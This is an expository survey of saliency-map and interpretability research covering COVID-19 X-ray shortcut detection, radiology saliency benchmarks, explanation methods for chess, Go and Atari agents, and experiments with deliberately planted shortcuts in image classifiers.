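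To find out what caused the drop, the team used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here real X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Gradient methods can highlight a watermark that a network never learned to use, so the highlighted features were only possible causes of the drop.

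Generated images provided a second line of evidence. The team trained one network, G, to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks tried to tell the altered X-rays from real ones. A penalty on

‖F(G(x)) − x‖

kept the changes reversible, so that G altered the patient's X-ray instead of inventing a new one. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. But they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness along the borders.

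This method doesn't need a saliency map and can reveal differences that a map would miss. The generators learned what distinguishes the two sources, but a detector may not use those differences. To check, the researchers gave the altered X-rays to the detectors, which reliably switched to the opposite answer. They concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the detectors used. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the generators made all the changes at once and a single strong change could have been enough.

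The most direct evidence comes from swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The detector's output for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, raising the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The output for the positive X-ray fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive X-ray's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's output more.

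They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive X-rays. This multiplied the detector's odds of COVID-19 by several hundred, although it still gave the right answer. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker or the position of the shoulders can matter a great deal, but not how much either matters on average.

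A test at an outside hospital can miss such shortcuts. Positioning differed between positive and negative patients in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Shortcuts may therefore account for part of the 0.76 and 0.70 scores too.

### Cues that have no location

A map can highlight a marker because the marker occupies one place in the picture, whereas a scanner's contrast or sharpness affects the whole image. If a network's output is the average brightness of N pixels, every pixel has the same gradient, 1/N, and the correct map is a uniform grey.

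Contrast is worse. If the output is the standard deviation σ of the pixel values and μ is their average, the gradient for pixel i is

∂σ/∂x_i = (x_i − μ)/(Nσ).

The pixels furthest from the average get the largest scores, whether they are very bright or very dark. On a chest X-ray, these would include the metal marker. Removing the marker would hardly change the output, because it covers so little of the picture, but a viewer would conclude from the scores that the network relies on it.

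*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in the data instead of in a saliency map. It uses networks, called "detectives," that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a collection, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections that medical professionals assembled.

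This doesn't show whether a particular detector uses the shortcut, but changing the contrast of the test X-rays and running the detector again would. A clean result also doesn't rule out properties for which nobody has trained a detective.

### Do the maps find the disease?

Radiologists often hope that a saliency map will show them where the disease is. Arun and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two tasks in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. The tasks were outlining a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and detecting pneumonia, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. The researchers checked whether the maps located the disease and passed the randomisation test, and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps.

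Every method failed at least one criterion, and all eight located disease less well than networks trained for that purpose. Five failed the randomisation test on the pneumothorax images but only two on the pneumonia images, so whether a method passed again depended on the task. Most methods also gave less consistent results between networks than the specialised networks did. This inconsistency isn't necessarily an error in the maps, since two networks trained separately may use different parts of an X-ray.

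*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating findings. One group of radiologists outlined the findings, and another marked the same X-rays independently to show how closely humans agree. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists.

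Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, later used the same benchmark to check whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 520 findings. It did for 57.5% of them with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer ViT-B/16, while the radiologists' own points fell inside for 88.8%.

The result depended heavily on the disease. The DenseNet's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on the NIH X-rays, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time on X-rays from Vietnam. The score for enlarged hearts is less impressive than it looks, because the heart is in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray and a map that always peaked there would also score well.

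Locating lesions with saliency maps is even harder in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

Poor overlap has two explanations. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score badly, even though it had revealed a dangerous shortcut. The shortcut is dangerous because patients who arrive at the emergency department don't have a tube yet. The score could be just as low if the network correctly used the thin rim of air but the map was too coarse to show it.

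The specialised networks' success shows that the X-rays contain enough information to locate the disease, but those networks learned from outlines, and a classifier trained only on labels may use something else. A direct test would separately cover the disease, the highlighted area and, as a control, equally large patches elsewhere, then compare the effects on the class score. For hospitals that only want the location, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to find it.

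### Can a map warn of a mistake?

Even a map that locates disease poorly might be useful if it looked different when the classifier was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on NIH X-rays, then tested both on another 21,834 X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions, covering up to twelve findings per X-ray. Of the findings each network reported, between 47% and 66% were wrong, depending on the network and site.

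They summarised each map by its enrichment:

E = (share of the importance inside the chest) / (share of the picture that the chest covers).

If the chest fills half the picture and gets 80% of the importance, E is 1.6. A uniform map gives an E of 1. The network's confidence was the distance, in log odds, between its output and the threshold for reporting the finding.

The researchers then used AUROC to measure how well each number separated correct reports from false alarms. The last column gives the change when they added enrichment to a detector that already used confidence and the stability of the output when the X-ray was mirrored. They had fitted this detector at NIH. The results for the DenseNet with Grad-CAM were:

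| Site | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it changed the result by at most 0.005. Allowing for uncertainty, the study rules out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

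In Hanoi, adding the maps made the detector worse. It had learned to treat more concentrated maps as a sign of a false alarm because the two were slightly more likely to occur together at NIH, but in Hanoi such maps were more likely to accompany a correct report. LIME and SHAP maps of the DenseNet shifted in the same direction, so the problem wasn't limited to Grad-CAM. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction, but the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

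Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of diseases. Suppose reports of an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps and reports of fluid have diffuse ones. If the heart reports are usually wrong at one hospital and the fluid reports are usually wrong at the other, concentrated maps will predict mistakes at the first and correct answers at the second, even though the maps contain no information about any individual report. When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, enrichment was nearly useless at both NIH and Hanoi.

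The mathematics of the DenseNet also helps to explain the result. Its activation map, summed over all H × W cells, equals

H × W × (class score − a constant).

The map thus spreads the class score over the image. The strong apparent evidence behind a confident false alarm usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct report. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's reports had an enrichment below 1, so a viewer would rarely have seen a map that highlighted mostly areas outside the chest.

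Enrichment is a crude summary, however, because a map that highlights the healthy lung scores as highly as one that highlights the diseased lung. A radiologist might notice the difference, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists use the maps.

The DenseNet's confidence was modestly useful for spotting false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6% of its reports were false alarms. The rate was 42.1% among the more confident half of the reports and 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated maps.

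Some of the worst mistakes could be fixed without maps or confidence scores. At Stanford, the DenseNet detected only 0.8% of patients with fluid in the lungs (oedema), down from 42.4%. Yet it still ranked patients with oedema above the others fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.83. The threshold set at NIH was too high for Stanford, and a hospital could correct that with a small sample of its own labelled X-rays.

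## Which pieces matter to a chess or Go program

Researchers can take a knight off the board, run a chess program again and compare its moves. A chest X-ray doesn't allow such a clean test, because nobody can remove the pneumonia and leave the rest of the patient unchanged. In a game, researchers can also set up new positions to test an explanation of the program's play. However, a move is usually part of a plan, and a saliency map scores only what is on the board or screen at one moment.

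Researchers adapted the maps for board games from a method for Atari video games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained agents (programs that learn to collect points) to play games such as Pong and Breakout. Each agent's network receives the screen as 80 by 80 pixels and outputs a policy, which scores each possible action, such as "left" or "fire", and a value, which estimates the points still to come.

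To make a map, the software blurs a small round patch of the screen:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

where I is the screen, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. The patch gets two importance scores:

policy score = ½ × Σ_a [π_a(I) − π_a(I′)]²

value score = ½ × [V(I) − V(I′)]²,

where π_a is the raw score for action a and V is the value. With one patch every five pixels, a map needs 256 patches. Squaring the differences discards their direction, so the map can't show whether a patch counted for or against the chosen action. The policy score also adds up the changes for all actions, so a patch can score highly only because it affects an action the agent was never going to choose. This is a bigger problem in chess, where a player often has 30 or more legal moves.

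### Removing one piece at a time

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA, a method for explaining a particular move. SARFA removes each piece in turn, except the kings, which every legal chess position must have. After each removal, the program evaluates its moves again. For every move a, SARFA uses a number Q(a) that estimates how well the game will go after that move. It turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula, as an image classifier does with its class scores.

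The first part of the importance score is D, the drop in the probability of the chosen move when the piece disappears. The second part checks what happens to all the other moves. SARFA applies the softmax formula to those moves alone, before and after the removal, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL = Σ_a P′(a) × log[P′(a) / P(a)],

where P and P′ are a move's probabilities before and after the removal. The divergence is 0 if the other moves remain equally attractive relative to one another. SARFA converts it to a factor K = 1/(1 + KL), which lies between 0 and 1, and takes the harmonic mean of K and D:

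S = 2KD / (K + D).

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. If D = 0.4 and the divergence is 0.25, then K = 0.8 and the score is 0.64/1.2 = 0.53. With the same D and a divergence of 3, K is 0.25 and the score is 0.2/0.65 = 0.31.

In one of the positions in the paper, White moves a bishop to b6, where it traps Black's queen and rook while a white knight protects it. White's own queen plays no part in this, but losing her would make every white move worse. A black pawn on c6 is also irrelevant to the move, but removing it would make a different bishop move more attractive. With invented Q-values for the chosen move and two alternatives, the calculation looks like this:

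| Removed piece | Q of chosen move | Q of alternatives | D | KL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 and 1 | – | – | – |
| White queen | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White knight | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Black pawn | 2 | 3 and 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

An older method by Rahul Iyer and colleagues uses only the drop in Q for the chosen move, so it would give the queen 1, the knight 2 and the pawn 0. SARFA fixes the problem with the queen, but in this example it scores the pawn nearly as high as the knight. The map printed for the real position leaves the pawn out, but K can reduce the score of such a piece only partly, not to zero. With 30 equally good alternatives, the divergence can't exceed log 30, or 3.4, so a piece with D = 0.4 would still score at least 0.29.

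The scores also depend on the units of Q. If the program multiplied all its evaluations by ten, it would choose the same moves, but the knight's score would rise to 1.00 and the pawn's to 0.74. The formula also fails for a piece that counts against the chosen move, because removing it makes D negative. With K = 0.8 and D = −0.4, the score would be −1.6, outside SARFA's intended range of 0 to 1.

### Puzzles with and without maps

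Most of the chess maps in *Explain Your Move* are for Stockfish 10, which has no neural network. It searches possible continuations and rates the resulting positions by hand-built rules. The appendix adds maps for LeelaZero, which has a neural network. For Go, Puri and colleagues used MiniGo, which also has one.

They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 club-level players, with a map from one of three methods or with no map:

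| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer's method as slightly better than no map, but its table shows that players did far worse with them than with no map. Maps from both older methods hurt players' performance, which suggests that a map that highlights the wrong pieces is worse than none.

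SARFA's success is harder to interpret. The map explains the move that Stockfish chose, which in a puzzle is almost always the solution. One printed map for a queen sacrifice colours the queen and the rook and bishop that deliver checkmate afterwards. Such a map gives players a good hint, which should help them whether or not it describes how the program works.

In a second test, three experts marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and a piece counted as important if most of them marked it. SARFA's scores separated these pieces from the others with an AUROC of 0.92, better than both older methods. The harmonic mean also did better than other ways of combining D and K. The test measures agreement with people rather than with the program, an objection Sarpong and Commey also raised about outlines drawn on photographs.

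If the one correct move in a chess puzzle is a bishop attack that fails without a knight, any program that evaluates positions correctly will lower its estimate of that move when the knight is removed. Two such programs would produce the same Q-values and the same saliency map, even if one searched millions of positions and the other used a single pass through a neural network. A player may therefore learn a good deal about the position from the map but very little about how the program found its move.

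The evidence for Go consists of individual examples, with no test across many positions. In one example, four white stones threaten three black ones, and MiniGo places a black stone to start surrounding the white stones. The method of Greydanus and colleagues highlighted almost every stone on the board. SARFA highlighted the four white stones and the black stones near them, which fits how a player would describe the move's purpose.

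### Why boards are harder than photographs

Blurring one patch of a dog photograph leaves a photograph of the same dog, but removing a piece from a chess position creates a different position, where the best move may change for reasons unrelated to the original position. Suppose a bishop defends an important square but also blocks its own side's rook. Removing the bishop weakens the square and frees the rook. If the two effects cancel, the bishop gets a score of 0 even though both are important.

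Some removals also produce positions that can't occur. If a black knight shields the black king from a white rook, removing the knight when it is White's turn leaves Black in check, which the rules forbid. The program's evaluation may then be meaningless, as a network's output may be for an out-of-distribution photograph. In Go, removing a stone leaves a legal arrangement. But players capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and each removal gives the neighbouring stones an extra empty point.

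Empty squares cause another problem. A rook's attack can depend entirely on an open column, but those squares have no pieces to remove. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding pieces instead. That would show whether blocking a square matters, though the result would depend on which piece the software added. They also acknowledge that scoring pieces separately ignores how they work together. If two knights defend the same bishop and one is enough, removing either knight changes nothing, so both score 0, just as a ruler and an ink circle do under occlusion.

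The map also leaves out the order of the moves. In the queen sacrifice, White's queen captures on h7, Black's king has to take it, and White's rook moves to h5 with checkmate. The bishop matters because it guards g6, where the king would otherwise escape. The map colours the three white pieces, but readers have to work out the plan themselves or take it from the caption. A player who saw only the colours could imagine several other plans with the same pieces.

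### Training a network to hide pieces

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, argue that perturbation methods don't suit chess at all, because these methods need altered inputs that stay close to the original, and two boards that look almost the same can require completely different play. A test from *Explain Your Move* weakens this argument a little. When researchers removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant from each puzzle, SARFA's AUROC stayed at 0.92, so some removals evidently leave the main point of a position intact. The objection is stronger for important pieces, because removing one can completely change the play a position requires.

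Hammersborg and Strümke also tried Grad-CAM, the gradient method that weights the channels of a late convolutional layer. They objected that its maps highlighted some important pieces and squares but left others blank, although the rest of the position surely affected the network's output too. That assumption is reasonable, but they didn't test it by changing the blank parts. Grad-CAM is also weak here because the value stored at a square in the last layer may depend on pieces anywhere on the board. In a network with 3 by 3 filters, information can cross the whole chessboard in seven layers, and their network has 20 blocks of layers.

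Their alternative puts a small network, the masker, in front of the chess network. The masker receives the full board and computes a probability P for each square and each kind of piece. The software then keeps each piece with that probability and hides it otherwise. The chess network receives only the pieces that remain and has to predict the moves that an already trained network would choose. The two learn together by minimising

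prediction error + λ × Σ P,

where λ sets the price of showing a piece. The masker is supposed to learn to show only what the chess network needs, and its probabilities serve as the map.

This method has two advantages over removing pieces from a finished network's board. The chess network has trained on boards with hidden pieces, so such boards are not new to it. The method also guarantees that a hidden piece never reaches the chess network directly. However, the map describes this new network, not the one it imitates, and training was often unstable.

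The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the masker has access to every piece and its choice of which to show can carry information about the ones it hides. Suppose it shows a pawn in the corner only when the black king is on g8. The chess network could learn to infer the king's position from the pawn, and the map would still mark the king as unimportant. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect a problem of this kind, writing that the method may obscure information rather than remove it. ROAR has a similar weakness, because the shape of a hole in a photograph can reveal the removed object.

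One of their own examples suggests that the map can reflect how predictable a piece's position is, as well as how important the piece is. In a puzzle with checkmate in one move, the king about to be checkmated received a low probability. It stood on a common square next to a rook, so the chess network could probably guess its position. When they moved the king to an unusual square, its probability rose considerably. In another puzzle, the masker gave a very low probability to the bishop that had to make the winning move, and the network appears to have missed the solution.

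### Testing stories about Atari agents

In video games, researchers can test an explanation drawn from a saliency map by changing the game. Greydanus and colleagues drew several such explanations, including one for a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. Just before that shot, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of actions that worked against this one predictable opponent. They had first thought that it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen.

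The conclusion may be right, but the network's memory could also explain the map. The method blurs only the current screen, and the network retains information from earlier ones. It could use that information to infer the ball's position, so blurring the ball once might hardly affect the output even if the agent was tracking it closely. Playing the agent against a less predictable opponent would be a better test.

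They also tested their method by planting a cue. They trained one group of agents with pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the action an expert agent would choose, and another group with meaningless pixels in the same place. The maps clearly distinguished the two groups. When 31 students watched videos of one agent from each group playing Breakout, 11 picked the agent trained without real hints as more robust. After seeing the maps, 18 did. This is good evidence that the method can reveal a simple cue in a known place, but explaining a strategy is much harder.

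Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and 40 offered an explanation of an agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent whose maps suggested that it had memorised positions. The researchers placed an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent carried on as before without eating it.

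Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using versions of Atari games in which they could set the position of every object. This avoids unnatural blurs, because the game draws each new screen in the usual way. They also warn against changes that alter more than the experimenter intends, which researchers who study causation call "fat-hand" interventions. Removing a chess piece is often one of these.

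In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often break a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general, its maps should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's importance fell if it moved left and rose if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern, so the highlighting depended on where the tunnel was.

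This rules out a general explanation, but an agent may still learn to use tunnels in certain places. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained different Breakout agents, which dug their tunnels at the sides of the wall, and used LRP maps to follow six of them through training. In the maps, the ball became important first, then the paddle, and the tunnel areas began to gain importance after about 40 of the 200 rounds of training. The agents began digging tunnels at about the same time, so the maps match the behaviour, but only for tunnels at the edges.

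The second experiment used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often gave the displayed score as much importance as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then played worse, by different amounts, often because it died early. This confirmed that its output depended on the score, as the maps indicated. But the score's importance on the maps changed over time in nearly the same way in every version of the game, so the maps didn't show which changes would hurt play most. They also couldn't show how the agent used the score, for example as a clock or a guide to its route.

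The third story was that the agent watches for enemies that come close. In the blur maps, nearer enemies scored slightly higher during normal play, with correlations between distance and importance of −0.19 to −0.32, so a viewer who watched the game with its maps could easily have believed this story. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction.

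Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for establishing them. Greydanus and colleagues used them this way. Their maps for a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent hardly highlighted the ghosts, so they checked the game's scoring rules and found that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it, which anyone can confirm without a map.

Lapuschkin and colleagues report that their agent played Video Pinball better than people do. The LRP maps highlighted the ball and the scoring switches but never the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agent didn't use the flippers at all. It nudged the table to steer the ball through one switch four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to another switch to score indefinitely. It never nudged hard enough to trigger the game's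 tilt penalty, though a real pinball machine would probably have ended the game after a few such nudges.

The agent's actions confirm that it relied on nudging, and counting how often it pressed the flipper buttons would have shown this without a map. The map is needed for the further claim that the picture of the flippers didn't affect the agent's choices. It can't fully support that claim, because the LRP settings passed on only positive contributions, so a flipper that counted against the chosen action would have been as invisible as one that had no effect. Erasing the flippers from the screen and checking whether the agent still chose the same actions would settle the question.

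### Changing what happens inside the network

Some recent work on chess changes the network's internal values during the calculation instead of changing the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program. The full program also searches through future positions, but the study used only the network, which picks a move in one pass. The aim was to find out whether the network calculates future moves during that pass or uses only patterns in the current position.

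Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. It originally received earlier boards as well, so Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to need only the current one. This makes it easier to create altered boards, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same version. The main technique, activation patching, works as follows:

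1. Make a small change to a puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affects Leela's move but hardly affects a weaker network's.
2. Run Leela on the changed board and save its internal values.
3. Run Leela on the original puzzle, but at one layer replace the values for one square with the saved ones.
4. Let the calculation finish and measure how far the log odds of the correct move have fallen.

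In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The changed square had the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

The same pattern appeared on average over 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, replacing the values for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, lowered them by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. In the example, the rook moves to an empty square, h4, so a map made by removing pieces would give that square no score. Replacing the internal values shows that the square matters, and at which stage of the calculation.

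Jenner and colleagues also found that a single weight in one of Leela's twelfth-layer attention heads often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square. An attention head is a part of a transformer that passes information between squares, and each of Leela's heads has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

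The researchers also trained a simple program to read the third move from Leela's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when reading from a copy of Leela with random weights. This test alone shows only that the information is present, but together with the patching results, it is strong evidence that Leela's choice often depends on its prediction of its own later move.

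Jenner and colleagues' evidence comes only from puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The effects were smaller when the first two moves ended on different squares. They also examined only one known line of play, so they didn't test whether Leela compares several plans, and they don't fully explain how the network calculates the later move.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network can compute the right move and then play a different one. They found its top-ranked move after each layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers. These intermediate rankings were meaningful, because play became steadily stronger when moves were taken from deeper layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output didn't. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by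 the same selection rules.

In these "forgotten" puzzles, 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. The network still looked ahead, since patching experiments gave results similar to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97.0% of the puzzles, Leela's value output was also higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. About 63% of the solutions were lost only in the last step of the last layer.

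A saliency map of the final output might show which pieces led the network to choose the quiet move, but it wouldn't show that the network had rated the winning sacrifice higher a few layers earlier. Removing pieces from the board wouldn't reveal this either, because the piece needed for the sacrifice was already there and the network had used it.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They measured which chess concepts each layer favoured, such as king safety or threats, and found a shift towards safer ones in the late layers. When they adjusted the internal values to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't show how precise the adjustment was. Most of these puzzles require a sacrifice, so a general push towards aggressive moves would also solve many of them. Counting how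 many previously solved quiet positions the network gets wrong after the same adjustment would help distinguish a precise correction from a general push.

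## Shortcuts planted on purpose

Nobody knew in advance whether the Stanford network relied on rulers or the pneumonia detectors relied on metal markers, so a map that highlighted them couldn't be checked. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They add a false cue, such as a tag, to the training images of one class and train a network. They then confirm with an intervention that the network uses the cue, and check whether saliency maps reveal it. They also train a second network without the cue, to measure how often the maps highlight the cue when the network doesn't use it.

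In these experiments, the maps often confirmed a visible cue that the researchers already knew about. They were much less useful to people who didn't know what to look for, and they highlighted cues that a network ignored.

### Birds in the sky, dogs in the bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When they tested it on backgrounds without animals, it still gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time. Testing it on a dog pasted onto the sky would have shown whether it followed the animal or the background when the two conflicted.

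The team compared maps from 15 saliency methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. They used SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, which square SmoothGrad's noisy maps or take their variance, scored below 0.08.

An evenly marked background may be the wrong ideal, because a network could rely on just a few bamboo stalks. The team therefore made a second ideal map, weighted by the network's own map of the background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this map, and the two that had scored lowest before now scored highest. But high scores are easy to get in this comparison, because both pictures contain the same bamboo and a method that only traced edges would also score well. Maps from a network trained on varied backgrounds would show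 how much of the similarity comes from edges.

The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

| Map | Sound network | Network that used the background |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
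| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

This is some of the better evidence that maps can warn people. With two of the three methods, the rating fell by two points, and most participants said the maps of the flawed network did not highlight what they expected, though some of them still recommended it. Everyone saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the networks from the predictions alone. When the network had other faults, such as wrong labels in its training data, participants rejected it mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

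### Confirming a cue that the inspector knows

Participants could easily notice a bamboo forest. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the cue is less obvious and the inspector doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared with "pre-puberty".

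They measured each network's reliance on the cue with a spurious score:

score = P(predicts "pre-puberty" with the tag, given that it predicted another class without the tag).

Suppose a network assigns 160 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 144 of these predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 144/160 = 0.9. The team counted a network as using the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its scores for all three cues and every class were below 0.1. They trained five networks for each condition.

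They then compared the shortcut networks' maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue. For tagged hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.67 for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and 0.81 for guided backpropagation. For comparison, unrelated natural images score below 0.005. The results for the stripes were similar, so the maps did mark both cues.

For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, although the networks relied on the blur just as heavily. One likely reason is that blurring removes edges, which many of these methods tend to highlight. But another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for hand X-rays with blur. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

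In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Julie Shah also planted visible and non-visible cues. They controlled how much a network depended on each cue so they could measure precisely how well the maps reflected that dependence. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou's team also found that the methods did not work for non-visible cues.

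### False alarms from sound networks

A map that marks the tag is useful evidence only if the maps of sound networks leave it alone. The team therefore added the tag to test images, made maps for both kinds of network, and compared all of them with the ideal map that marked only the tag:

| Method | Hands, shortcut | Hands, sound | Knees, shortcut | Knees, sound | Dogs, shortcut | Dogs, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
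| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The sound networks' maps resembled the ideal map nearly as closely as the shortcut networks' maps did. For dogs, the plain gradient even marked the tag more clearly in the sound networks. Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity to the ideal map in all three tasks, for both the shortcut networks and the sound ones. Someone who saw a single map with a bright tag could hardly tell which kind of network had produced it. The watermark experiment with cats and dogs led to the same conclusion in 2026.

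The table may somewhat exaggerate the false alarms. The ideal map is blank except for a small tag, so any map with large blank areas partly resembles it. Also, a sound network only had to keep its answer when the tag was added, so its class score could still have changed a little. If it did, a map that marked the tag would be partly right about what the output depends on.

When inspectors suspect that a network relies on a tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise them to make saliency maps of images that contain the tag, for the class that the tag predicts. But the inspectors can test their suspicion more directly by removing the tag and running the network again.

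### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may have only images without it. To simulate this, the team compared the maps of shortcut and sound networks on untagged images. If the maps look alike, the inspector can't use them to detect the shortcut. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other three methods.

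On the paper's scale, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But the difference may not have been a useful warning, because gradient maps are noisy. Maps from two networks without a planted shortcut might differ just as much if the networks were trained from different random starts. The inspector also has no shortcut-free network to compare with.

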